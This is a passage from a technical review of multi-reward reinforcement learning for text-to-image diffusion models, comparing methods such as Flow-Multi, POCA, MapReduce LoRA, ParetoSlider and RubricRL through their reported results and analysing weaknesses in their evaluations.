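For four images and four rewards, this is $1-\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac{3}{81}-\tfrac{1}{256}\approx 0.85$.

| Images per prompt | 2 rewards | 3 rewards | 4 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 16 | 21% | 41% | 59% |
| 24 | 16% | 33% | 52% |
| 256 | 2% | 8% | 17% |

On these assumptions, Flow-Multi removes an average of only about 0.6 images from each prompt's four. Ties make the filter stricter. If all four images pass the GenEval check, only the other three rewards can distinguish them, and 72% survive on average. Fewer images also survive if the rewards tend to agree, and more if they conflict. Lee and Choi's training code records the share of images that survive, but they don't report it. Lee and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of Parrot's images were undominated with a batch size of 256, and that the share rose slightly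 during training. Independent rewards would be expected to leave 17%, so the higher share suggests some conflict between Parrot's four rewards.

The filter is weakest when there are many rewards, which is when it is supposed to be most needed. With enough rewards, nearly every image is undominated. Barring ties, the image with the highest score on any one reward always passes, however badly it does on the others. In the example with two boats at sunset, the flat grey picture with both boats and the magnificent sunset with no boats would both pass.

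Pareto selection can't remove an image that exploits one reward well enough to get the group's top score on it, because no other image dominates it. The image stays in the training set, and its effect on training then depends on the sum of the rewards. This undercuts one of Lee and Choi's main claims, that a plain sum might favour images that exploit one reward and degrade the others, and that Pareto selection prevents this.

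### What Flow-Multi's results show

Flow-Multi raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.70 to 0.87. Most of the gain came from prompts that specify a position (0.27 to 0.80) or tie a colour to an object (0.55 to 0.80). The test prompts did not appear in training, but the same detector-based pipeline produced both the test score and one of the four training rewards. The result therefore shows that the model learned to do what that reward measures. Lee and Choi acknowledge the overlap and say they don't treat this reward as an independent measure of generalisation.

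Lee and Choi (2025) compare this result with their own rerun of Flow-GRPO, which gained two points and reached only 0.72. The original run by Liu and colleagues gained 32 points, going from 0.63 to 0.95. In their submitted manuscript, Lee and Choi say they used the original hyperparameters, and they give the original score as 0.92. Given the much smaller gain, something evidently went wrong in the rerun. It may have stopped too early, since Flow-GRPO needs thousands of iterations.

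The next table shows how each run changed the scores of its own starting model. The original Flow-GRPO column is for the version with the drift penalty.

| Score | Original Flow-GRPO | Lee and Choi's rerun | Flow-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | +0.32 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Aesthetic | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| DeQA (image quality) | −0.06 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| ImageReward | +0.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
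| PickScore | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.18 | +0.01 | −0.07 |

The starting scores differ between the two papers, so the first column is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the original Flow-GRPO was trained on GenEval alone and improved all three preference scores. Flow-Multi slightly lowered PickScore, even though PickScore was one of its rewards. It preserved the aesthetic score, which was also a reward.

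There is also little sign that the single reward generalised badly. Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, where accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Their training prompts asked for two to four objects, but accuracy on prompts for five or six also rose, from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, the model improved in six categories out of seven and got slightly worse on texture. Other researchers found that this model was brittle, for example that it was sensitive to rewording. Flow-Multi may well have the same problem, since it also trains on GenEval's prompts, but Lee and Choi didn't test for it.

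The most important missing comparison is with a plain weighted sum of the same four rewards. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the better balance comes from the filter or from adding an aesthetic score and PickScore to the GenEval reward. Lee and Choi conclude that human evaluations confirm the improvement, but they report no human evaluation.

### POCA: learning from the worst images as well

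*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Flow-Multi lacks. It studies images that contain lettering, such as posters and shop signs, where making the text accurate often makes the rest of the picture worse. The rewards were an OCR score for text accuracy, CLIP for prompt match and HPS v2.1 for appearance.

POCA draws 16 images for each prompt and sorts them to find the undominated ones. It then reverses the sign of every reward and sorts again to find the images that don't dominate any other. Images in either set keep their advantages, and the rest have theirs set to zero. The model therefore still learns what to avoid, whereas Flow-Multi discards most of that information.

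If the rewards are independent, the formula above puts about 41% of the images in each set. The two sets overlap, since an image with the best lettering in the group but the worst looks and prompt match may be undominated and also dominate nothing. Sorting can't determine whether the model should imitate that image. That depends on the sign of its advantage, and therefore on how the algorithm combines the rewards.

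Fan and colleagues trained AnyText, an open model for images with text, for 300 steps in each of several ways. The results for English prompts were:

| Training | Sentences fully correct | Closeness of letters | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| Equal-weight sum, all images | 72.5% | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Undominated images only | 72.3% | 0.883 | 0.899 | 0.271 |
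| Worst images only | 72.7% | 0.884 | 0.902 | 0.271 |
| Both sets | 73.8% | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Harmonic mean, all images | 74.0% | 0.888 | 0.903 | 0.268 |
| Both sets, prompts from easy to hard | 76.5% | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.269 |

Keeping only the undominated images, as Parrot and Flow-Multi do, was no better than simply summing the rewards. It scored slightly lower on both measures of text and slightly higher on CLIP. Training on the worst images alone did at least as well. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that DiffusionNFT collapsed without the branch that learns from bad images.

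The model trained on both sets scored 1.3 points higher on sentence accuracy than the weighted-sum model. But its letter score, the measure the OCR reward uses, was slightly lower, and so was its HPS. It therefore doesn't dominate the weighted-sum model, but makes a somewhat different trade-off. Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. On Chinese prompts, sentence accuracy rose by 0.9 points and HPS again fell.

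The harmonic mean poses more of a problem for the case for selection. It combines three scores into one number, $3/(1/r_1+1/r_2+1/r_3)$, which low scores pull down sharply. An image that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. With this number as its reward, plain GRPO needs no sorting, and it achieved slightly higher sentence accuracy than the two-sided selection in both languages (69.1% against 68.7% in Chinese). Fan and colleagues compare it only with their complete method (last row), which has an additional advantage.

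That advantage comes from the order of the prompts. At each of three stages, the complete method measures how well the current model spells the text for every prompt, then moves gradually from easy prompts to hard ones. This ordering added 2.7 points in English, twice as much as the two-sided selection did. A developer could use it with any reward. In a study with 22 participants and 50 sets of images, people preferred the complete method to the equal-weight sum on text accuracy, prompt following and looks. Because the complete method also reordered the prompts, the study doesn't show how much of that preference was due to selection.

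### The argument about reward limits

Ba and colleagues use the Pareto front as a target to move towards, not as a filter. Their motive is an argument about why reward hacking happens. Many methods that pass a reward's gradients back to the generator minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$$

where $C$ is one constant for all prompts. But prompts differ in how high a good picture can score, as Ba and colleagues found when they drew 50 images for each of 20 prompts and compared the ranges. For some prompts $C$ must lie above anything a good picture can reach. They argue that training then forces the score past that limit, which it can do only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

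The constant $C$ can't be the cause, because its gradient is zero and the updates are the same whether it is 1 or 1,000. A better version of the argument is that this loss pushes the score up equally hard however high it already is. If the best honest picture for a prompt scores 0.7, the loss pushes as hard at 0.7 and 0.9 as it does at 0.5. In contrast, the squared distance to the prompt's own limit, $(0.7-R)^2$, has a slope of −0.4 when $R$ is 0.5 and zero when $R$ reaches 0.7, so training on that prompt stops.

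Ba and colleagues tested this as a baseline by training on the squared distance between each reward and its estimated limit for the prompt. The results, given below, were no better than those of weighted sums. This may be partly because they estimated each limit as the highest reward among 50 images from the original model, which could be well below the highest possible reward.

### Moving images towards the front

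The full method has an offline phase with fixed targets and an online phase with targets that come from the model's latest images. The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and the rewards are CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP.

In the offline phase, the original model draws 50 images for each training prompt, and the algorithm stores the reward vectors on their Pareto front. During training, the model draws new images for the prompt, and the algorithm selects those that every stored point dominates. It then assigns these images target points on the front using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of points. The matching minimizes the total squared distance between the images' reward vectors and their targets.

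Suppose the front contains (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), and the new images score (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Matching each image to the nearer point gives a total squared distance of 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58, while the opposite matching gives 0.98. The plan with the smaller total pulls the images towards two different compromises rather than a single average. (The actual algorithm uses a smoothed plan that splits each image between several targets.) The total is the loss, and its gradients pass through the reward models into the generator.

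The scales of the rewards affect distance but not dominance. Among images for the same prompt, ICT scores had a standard deviation at least 100 times as large as that of HP scores. Unless the code rescales the scores, ICT would determine almost every match. Ba and colleagues don't mention rescaling, although the method's large gains on HP suggest that HP had some influence.

Every 100 steps, a vision-language model compares the latest images with examples of how training on each reward model tends to go wrong. If it detects early signs of damage, it drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In a test on 200 images, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time. The main run dropped HPS first and then CLIP. *Strong Reward Only*, an earlier presentation of the method, reports that using several rewards does not by itself prevent reward hacking,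 and that success depends critically on how reliable the reward models are.

The online phase began at step 800, with only ICT and HP left. In this phase, the model generated many images for the same prompt in parallel, and each image's targets were the images in that batch that dominated it. An undominated image had no target, so it did not contribute to the loss. The targets improved as the model did, so the stored fronts no longer limited how much it could improve.

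### Joint domination and joint collapse

Average scores can hide a trade-off, so Ba and colleagues propose two other measures. The joint domination rate is the share of images that beat the original model's image on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that lose on every reward. If the trained model were only as good as the original, both rates would be about 25% on two independent rewards and 6% on four. Neither measure reflects the size of the gains, so an image that scores much higher on three rewards and very slightly lower on the fourth doesn't count towards joint domination.

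The table gives percentages on PartiPrompts, a public set of test prompts. The weights are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

| Training | Wins on HP | Wins on HPS | Joint domination, ICT and HP | Joint domination, all four | Joint collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 90.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Sum with weights 2:3:2:3 | 56.4 | 86.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Sum with weights 4:4:1:1 | 57.2 | 79.9 | 29.5 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
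| Squared distance to prompt limits | 57.2 | 61.2 | 28.3 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Transport, offline phase only | – | – | 34.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Offline phase, weak rewards removed | – | – | 38.5 | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| Full method | 85.2 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The full method has the best joint scores, and Ba and colleagues' headline gain of 11 points is its lead over training on HP alone. The rows above it suggest that the gain comes from both removing weak rewards and adding the online phase. When the weak rewards were kept, the offline phase had a joint domination rate of 7.4% on all four rewards, barely above chance and well below both weighted sums. Removing them doubled the rate. The online phase, which used only the two remaining rewards, then added about two points on all four rewards and more than nine on ICT and HP.

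The weighted sums were also weak baselines. With weights of 4:4:1:1, HP had four times the weight of HPS, yet the trained model beat the original on HPS 80% of the time and on HP only 57%. HP scores vary less than a tenth as much as HPS scores do for the same prompt, so they would have little effect on a raw sum. Dividing each weight by the reward's spread would probably have given a different result. Ba and colleagues also didn't test a weighted sum of only ICT and HP, the two rewards that the full method ended up with. That sum could be a strong baseline, since training on HP alone beat every weighted sum of all four rewards on joint domination.

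They repeated the main comparison with ReFL, another method that trains on a reward's gradients. Joint domination on all four rewards was 13.5% with their method and 9.2% with the 2:3:2:3 sum, so the advantage is not limited to one training algorithm. Their method adds little computation, about 3% per step plus two hours to prepare the fronts.

Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts written by real users, judging both prompt fidelity and visual appeal. These are the full method's win rates:

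| Opponent | Full method preferred |
|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% |
| HP alone | 61.3% |
| HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Average of the weights of four single-reward models | 74.2% |
| Sum with weights 2:3:2:3 | 79.6% |
| Squared distance to prompt limits | 68.8% |

Ba and colleagues highlight a win rate of nearly 80% against the model trained on the weighted sum. That model did slightly worse than the untrained one, so training on the sum may not have improved the pictures. Each unrounded percentage in the study corresponds to a whole number out of 93, so there may have been as few as 93 comparisons per opponent. In that case, the margin of error would be about ten points, and the lead over the model trained on HP alone would only just be statistically significant.

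## Can one model offer many trade-offs?

Most of the methods described so far produce a generator with one fixed balance between its rewards, but users don't all want the same balance. Someone designing a poster needs correct lettering and may accept a duller picture, while someone collecting ideas for a film set may prefer a striking picture even if the lettering is wrong. A developer could train a separate model for every balance, but three rewards weighted in steps of 10% would already require 66 models. Training one model and letting users adjust the balance with a slider would take less compute.

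### Averaging networks and requesting scores

In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Ramé, Couairon and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

$$\theta=\lambda_1\theta_1+\dots+\lambda_M\theta_M$$

The user chooses the proportions $\lambda_m$ after training, and the averaged network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Averaging works here because all the copies start from the same pretrained model, and performance tends to stay high along the straight line between the weights of such copies, a property called linear mode connectivity. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network.

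Other methods combine the copies' predictions instead of their parameters. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) does this with two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a different reward. Its method scored higher than Rewarded Soups on both prompt match and aesthetics in most settings, but generation is slower because both models have to run.

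Language-model researchers found ways to do this with a single network. Directional Preference Alignment gives the model a direction in the space of rewards, such as more helpfulness and less length. Rewards-in-Context writes the scores of each training answer into its prompt, so that a user can later request high scores. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to images from the start of training. It scores 16 million training images on seven rewards and gives the generator those scores alongside the caption. At generation time, the user requests a level for each reward.

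### Repeated averaging in MapReduce LoRA

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, average several times during training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large matrix $W$ in the network and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Such a set of corrections is called an adapter. One round works as follows:

1. Flow-GRPO trains one adapter for each reward, all starting from the same base model.
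2. The method averages the adapters, with equal proportions by default.
3. It adds the average to the base model, resets the adapters and starts the next round from the merged model.

With a single round, the method is the same as Rewarded Soups. For the same total number of training steps, ten rounds scored higher than one by 11.8% on GenEval, 10.7% on OCR and 1.6% on PickScore. Shorter rounds presumably help because the adapters have less time to diverge before the method averages them.

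Chen and colleagues offer a proof that repeated averaging converges to the best average reward. An equal-weight sum has the same target, so in theory the two methods differ only in how they reach it. The proof is only approximately right, however. The merged model stops changing when the gradients at each adapter's own final position cancel, but the best average reward requires the gradients at the merged model to cancel. These conditions agree only when the rounds are very short.

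The main experiment used four rounds and three rewards. MPS and VILA, which score overall preference and aesthetics, were held out. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | OCR | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 | 11.68 | 6.03 |
| GenEval alone | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 | 11.81 | 6.10 |
| PickScore alone | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 | 12.66 | 6.76 |
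| OCR alone | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 | 11.75 | 6.01 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 | 12.13 | 6.19 |
| Joint, one reward per prompt | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 | 12.00 | 6.11 |
| Joint, PickScore averaged in | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.641 | 11.71 | 6.01 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 | 12.25 | 6.27 |

MapReduce LoRA dominates Rewarded Soups, so the averaged models are not Pareto-optimal, although *Rewarded soups* describes them that way. MapReduce LoRA does not dominate joint training, which trains one model on all three sets of prompts. The joint run with one reward per prompt scored slightly higher than MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and OCR but gained much less on PickScore, and changing the mixture of prompts didn't help much.

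The other joint run, the closest here to a weighted sum, averaged PickScore with the GenEval or OCR reward. It barely changed Stable Diffusion. On FLUX.1-dev, the same recipe raised GenEval from 0.67 to 0.88 and OCR from 0.573 to 0.952, so the Stable Diffusion result looks more like a failed run than a conflict between rewards. MapReduce LoRA still beat both joint runs on all three rewards on FLUX.1-dev, though its advantage was mainly in PickScore (22.95 against 22.11 for the better joint run).

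Users can change the proportions in which the last round's adapters are averaged, if the developer keeps those adapters. After one round, moving from 80% PickScore to 80% OCR (with 10% for each of the other rewards) raised the OCR score from 0.746 to 0.911 and lowered PickScore from 23.09 to 21.95. After three rounds, the same move raised OCR from 0.875 to 0.944 and lowered PickScore from 23.08 to 22.25. Prioritizing one reward therefore sacrificed less of the other after further training, which made adjustable proportions somewhat less necessary.

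Chen and colleagues also tried a control that needs fewer resources, called reward-aware token embeddings. A token embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word in the model's input. For each reward, the model with that reward's adapter generates images. Training adjusts only the embedding of a new, made-up word, so that the base model without the adapter imitates those images when the prompt ends in that word.

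On the base model, the three words recovered only 32% of the adapter's gain on GenEval, 17% on PickScore and 7% on OCR. Repeating a word ten times had little more effect than using it once, so repetition gives little control over the strength of the effect. When a prompt included several of the words, the first accounted for most of the gain. On FLUX.1-dev, which processes text and image together, the words had unstable effects.

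### How ParetoSlider trains one network for every weighting

Golan and colleagues give the network the weights themselves. ParetoSlider builds on DiffusionNFT, and one update works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a vector of weights $\omega$ that are at least zero and sum to one. Most draws are uniform over all such vectors. A fixed share puts all the weight on one reward, or on two if there are more, because uniform draws would never land exactly on the ends of the slider.
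2. The network receives the prompt and $\omega$ and generates a group of images.
3. Every reward model scores every image, and the algorithm normalises each reward's scores within the group.
4. It computes a separate DiffusionNFT loss $\mathcal L_m$ for each reward and adds them up as $\sum_m\omega_m\mathcal L_m$.
5. It adds a drift penalty and updates the network.

All images in a group share one prompt and one set of weights, so the algorithm compares only images made for the same balance. Over many updates, the network learns how its images should change as $\omega$ changes.

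Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a stack of processing blocks, each of which receives a vector describing how noisy the current image is. ParetoSlider uses a small network to turn $\omega$ into a second vector, which it adds to the first. It also adds a correction, produced by another small network, to the image features in every block. Both networks start with almost no effect, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

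How well conditioning works depends on where $\omega$ enters the model. When Golan and colleagues supplied $\omega$ as extra tokens in the prompt, control was weaker and the pictures tended to collapse towards one reward. Applying $\omega$ only after the last block made reward hacking easy. Conditioning can also fail completely. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a language model to solve mazes with the reward weights as an input, and it ended up with the same score whatever weights they entered.

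The extra networks add about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model. On six A100 processors, an epoch takes 17.3 minutes with fixed weights and 18 minutes with a slider for two rewards. Training the slider model for twelve epochs therefore takes about 3.6 hours, compared with about 17 hours for five fixed-weight models.

### Adding advantages or adding losses

Golan and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows when it matters that ParetoSlider adds losses instead of advantages. Let $A_m$ be an image's normalised advantage on reward $m$, and $r(A_m)$ the number between 0 and 1 that DiffusionNFT makes from it, clipping anything beyond $\pm c$. If $P$ and $N$ are the errors of the positive and negative branches, then

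$$\mathcal L_{\text{late}}-\mathcal L_{\text{early}}=\Big[\sum_m\omega_m r(A_m)-r\Big(\sum_m\omega_mA_m\Big)\Big](P-N)$$

Suppose $c=1$, the weights are equal, and an image has an advantage of +3 for looking like a sketch and −1 for photorealism. Averaging the advantages gives +1, so $r=1$ and training treats the image as a perfect example. Adding losses instead converts each advantage separately, giving 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so training treats the image as an ordinary one. This limits how far a very high score can make up for a poor one.

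But clipping never took effect in Golan and colleagues' own text-to-image runs, so Proposition 1 can't explain their results.

The "early" loss in the proposition uses advantages that the algorithm has already normalised for each reward. Ordinary early scalarisation adds raw rewards and normalises the total, which lets the reward with the larger spread dominate. Normalising the total also changes the size of the updates. If two equally weighted rewards have a correlation of −0.8, the average of their normalised scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, because the two mostly cancel. ParetoSlider leaves the signal at that size, so an even weighting produces small updates. Normalising the total scales the standard deviation back up to 1, even if much of the remaining signal is noise, which could push a model away from the middle of the slider.

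### The photorealism–sketch experiment

For their main test, Golan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to move between photorealism and sketches. The photorealism reward was PickScore with the words "A photorealistic, high quality, 4K, camera-captured snapshot of" added before the prompt. They tested the model on 100 new prompts, using a vision-language model to judge photorealism and CLIP to judge how sketch-like each picture was.

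They compared whole sets of settings by hypervolume. With two rewards, each setting is a point on a graph and covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point, here (0, 0). The hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. The points (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8) cover $0.9\times0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.56$. Adding a compromise at (0.7, 0.6) raises this to 0.60. A set can therefore score higher by having better settings or by including good compromises between the extremes.

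| Method | Hypervolume | Settings tested | Undominated settings | Mean hypervolume over four pairs of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.024 | 5 | 5 | 0.072 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.011 | 3 | 3 | 0.041 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.010 | 5 | 4 | 0.031 |
| Fixed weights, five models | 0.007 | 5 | 2 | 0.025 |

ParetoSlider came first in hypervolume with all four pairs of judges. The absolute values mean little, since its hypervolume ranged from 0.0014 to 0.247 depending on the pair. Two of the pairs judged sketches with a SigLIP classifier, which the paper elsewhere describes as the training reward for sketches, so those pairs may not have been fully held out.

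A finer test also included Diffusion Blend, which combines the predictions of two single-reward models. The table gives photorealism first and sketch second.

| Method | Sketch weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.37 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
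| Diffusion Blend | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Fixed weights | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.18 | – | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |

Golan and colleagues highlight the middle setting, a weight of 0.5, where ParetoSlider's photorealism score is twice Diffusion Blend's at the same sketch score. But that weight doesn't mean the same thing for each method, and a user would move the slider until the picture looked right. In the full sweep, the best photorealism scores at a sketch score of 0.16 were 0.50 for ParetoSlider, 0.45 for Diffusion Blend and 0.37 for Rewarded Soups, so ParetoSlider's lead over Diffusion Blend is small. Diffusion Blend also changed the picture more smoothly from one setting to the next, though it needs two models.

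The fixed-weight models were poorly spaced. Giving the sketch reward a quarter of the weight cut photorealism from 0.65 to 0.12, so four of the five models drew almost nothing but sketches. The sketch reward probably had a much larger spread than PickScore. If so, dividing each weight by its reward's spread, or trying weights between 0 and 0.25, might have filled the gap.

Golan and colleagues also compared ParetoSlider with Flow-Multi, which they plot as a single point that ParetoSlider's curve dominates. They leave Flow-Multi out of the tables because it has no slider to test. They trained it for 300 steps, following its original paper, so the point is weak evidence of what the method could reach.

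In two ablations, the researchers kept ParetoSlider's network and changed only the method of combining rewards. With equal weights, early scalarisation and a Tchebycheff rule both collapsed towards photorealism. The early scalarisation result is odd because the fixed-weight models collapsed towards sketches. Unequal spreads can't explain both results if the rewards were the same. But the rewards may have differed, since the paper names SigLIP as the sketch reward in one place and a vision-language model in another.

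The Tchebycheff result is only weak evidence against the rule itself, which is meant to improve the reward that falls furthest short. The ablation applied the rule to the DiffusionNFT losses, which for any one image share the same $P$ and $N$ and differ only in $r$. The reward with the largest loss therefore isn't necessarily the one that falls furthest short.

### Opposed styles and ordinary qualities

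Unlike most pairs of qualities, photorealism and sketching conflict. A picture of two boats can have both the right number of boats and a beautiful sunset, but making it look more like a photograph makes it look less like a drawing. Training can't produce a picture that scores highest on both styles, so a model without a slider between them can't fully satisfy both users who want photographs and users who want sketches.

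But a user can get a sketch by asking for one in the prompt. The prompt-rewriting baseline used a language model to add words requesting photorealism, a sketch or an even blend, with no slider training for the image model. It came second on hypervolume with only three settings. It covered nearly as wide a range of styles as ParetoSlider, and its pictures scored higher on aesthetics (0.594 against 0.568) and CLIPScore (0.278 against 0.254). ParetoSlider's main advantage in this experiment is fine control over the blend.

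Image editing is closer to an ordinary trade-off, because users usually want the edit they asked for and also want the rest of the picture left alone. Golan and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editing model, on these two goals:

| Method | Hypervolume | Largest visual jump between settings |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.169 ± 0.023 | 0.219 |
| Fixed weights, five models | 0.167 ± 0.024 | 0.277 |
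| Existing text-guidance setting | 0.162 ± 0.023 | 0.162 |
| Rewriting the instruction | 0.157 ± 0.023 | 0.301 |
| Existing image-guidance setting | 0.138 ± 0.022 | 0.349 |

By this measure, ParetoSlider's edits were about as good as those of the fixed-weight models, but it needed only one network instead of five. Adjusting the original model's text-guidance setting gave nearly as good results without any further training, and it changed the picture more smoothly.

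MIRO is a better example of a slider for ordinary quality. With every reward set to its maximum, a model with 0.36 billion parameters scored 68 on GenEval and 6.28 on aesthetics. When Dufour and colleagues lowered only the aesthetic setting, to 0.625 of the maximum, GenEval rose to 75 and the aesthetic score fell to 5.24. ImageReward rose slightly, while HPS v2 and PickScore stayed the same. Both settings beat the same model trained without reward inputs, which scored 57 on GenEval and 4.96 on aesthetics. A poster designer and a film artist could reasonably prefer different settings, and a prompt asking for "more accuracy" probably wouldn't have the same effect. Dufour and colleagues did not compare the slider with separate models trained on different weighted sums.

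### Training for a varied set of answers

A user may not know which balance they want until they see some examples. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) trains a language model to offer several answers that suit different balances, without requiring any weights as input. The model writes $m$ answers one after another in a single output, so each can differ deliberately from those before it. If $S$ is the set of answers and $\mathbf r(y)$ the reward vector of answer $y$, the reward for the whole output is

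$$R(S)=\mathbb E_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\ w\cdot\mathbf r(y)\Big]$$

where $w$ is a random set of weights, drawn uniformly. GRPO then uses this number as an ordinary scalar reward.

In the boat example, image A scored (1, 0), B scored (0, 1) and C scored (0.4, 0.4). Two copies of A have an average reward of 0.5, A with C has 0.58, and A with B has 0.75, so the formula favours the pair with both extremes. C can appear in a best set only when there is room for answers that add nothing. VPO therefore misses compromises like C, just as a weighted sum does.

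Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO with three answers per output on four language tasks. The table gives the average score of the best of 30 answers, chosen with the fixed weights that GRPO used in training. Two of the other baselines also used a single fixed reward. One trained the model to maximize the reward of the best of several separate answers, and the other had it write three answers per output, as VPO does.

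| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Best-of-several training | Three answers, fixed weights | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several sources | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Mazes with treasure and lava | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| Chains of reasoning | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| Calling software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

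VPO beat GRPO on every task, even though GRPO had trained on exactly the weights used in the test. But on each task, at least one of the other two fixed-weight methods achieved more than 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO, so much of the benefit comes from training for a set of answers, and varying the weights adds less. In the mazes, when each model had 30 attempts, the untrained model beat every trained one, including VPO, whose answers had slightly more varied rewards. On the first task, normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, made almost no difference.

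VPO's advantage depends on having several answers to choose from. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO did better with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO also needs rewards that vary separately. It did no better than the scalar methods on chatbot answers, where the five rewards rose and fell almost together.

Onoda and colleagues' MultiMaxPO is a close counterpart to VPO for images. It takes the best image for each reward separately, which is like limiting VPO's random weights to those that put all the weight on one reward. In a test with seven colour rewards calculated from the pixels, they drew 12 images per prompt and averaged the best score for each colour. This average rose from 0.236 to 0.370 with MultiMaxPO, but was 0.227 with GRPO that scored each image alone. A user could pick from such a set without adjusting a slider, but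 the developer has to decide in advance which kinds of variety to reward.

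## Can rubrics, gates and vetoes improve a weighted sum?

A developer who wants one fixed balance between qualities, rather than a slider or a varied set of pictures, can keep a single number per image and improve the formula behind it. A plain sum of learned scores treats every prompt alike, even though extra detail may be welcome in one picture and a mistake in another. It also gives full credit for a high preference score even when the reward model gave that score because of a flaw in the image. A nonlinear formula can address both problems and still produce a single number.

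Rubrics replace a vague overall score with explicit questions about the image. A gate turns a reward on only for prompts where it makes sense, and a veto cancels a reward when a checker finds a particular fault.

### A new checklist for each prompt

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, have the language model o4-mini write a checklist for every training prompt. It proposes ten criteria at a time over several rounds, with the aspects to check in a different order each time, and then picks the ten most important. The same model looks at each generated image and marks each criterion $y_i$ as 1 (fully met) or 0. The reward is the average:

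$$R=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i$$

This formula weights all ten criteria equally, although the paper describes the weighting as prompt-adaptive. The criteria themselves change with the prompt, so a prompt with many objects can get several criteria about objects. The reward is therefore an ordinary weighted sum of criteria better suited to each prompt.

Feng and colleagues compared this reward with others under the same training settings. AR-GRPO and X-Omni are earlier recipes that add several scores with fixed weights. The table gives overall GenEval scores for three generators. The first uses the Phi-3 language model to build images token by token.

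| Training reward | Phi-3 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| CLIPScore | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| HPS v2 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| AR-GRPO mix | 0.800 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| X-Omni mix | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| Checklist | 0.847 | 0.909 | 0.897 |

The checklist beat both fixed mixes on all three generators. Checklists are best at covering things like GenEval's object checks. The advantage was smaller on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. Qwen-Image scored 86.2 there with the checklist, 86.0 with UnifiedReward and 85.8 with the X-Omni mix.

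How well a checklist works depends on the model that marks it. Ten annotators checked 1,000 pairs of prompts and criteria, and found that 98.1% of the criteria fitted the prompt and that o4-mini's marks matched human judgement 94.8% of the time. Its mistakes were often in counting, for example when zebras overlapped. The weakest generator in the study often produced confusing pictures, and its GenEval counting score fell slightly during training (from 0.250 to 0.247) while every other category improved.

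### Learning general rules from people's choices

RubricRL mainly checks what the prompt asks for. *AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns about 20 general rules, and a weight for each, from 256 human comparisons:

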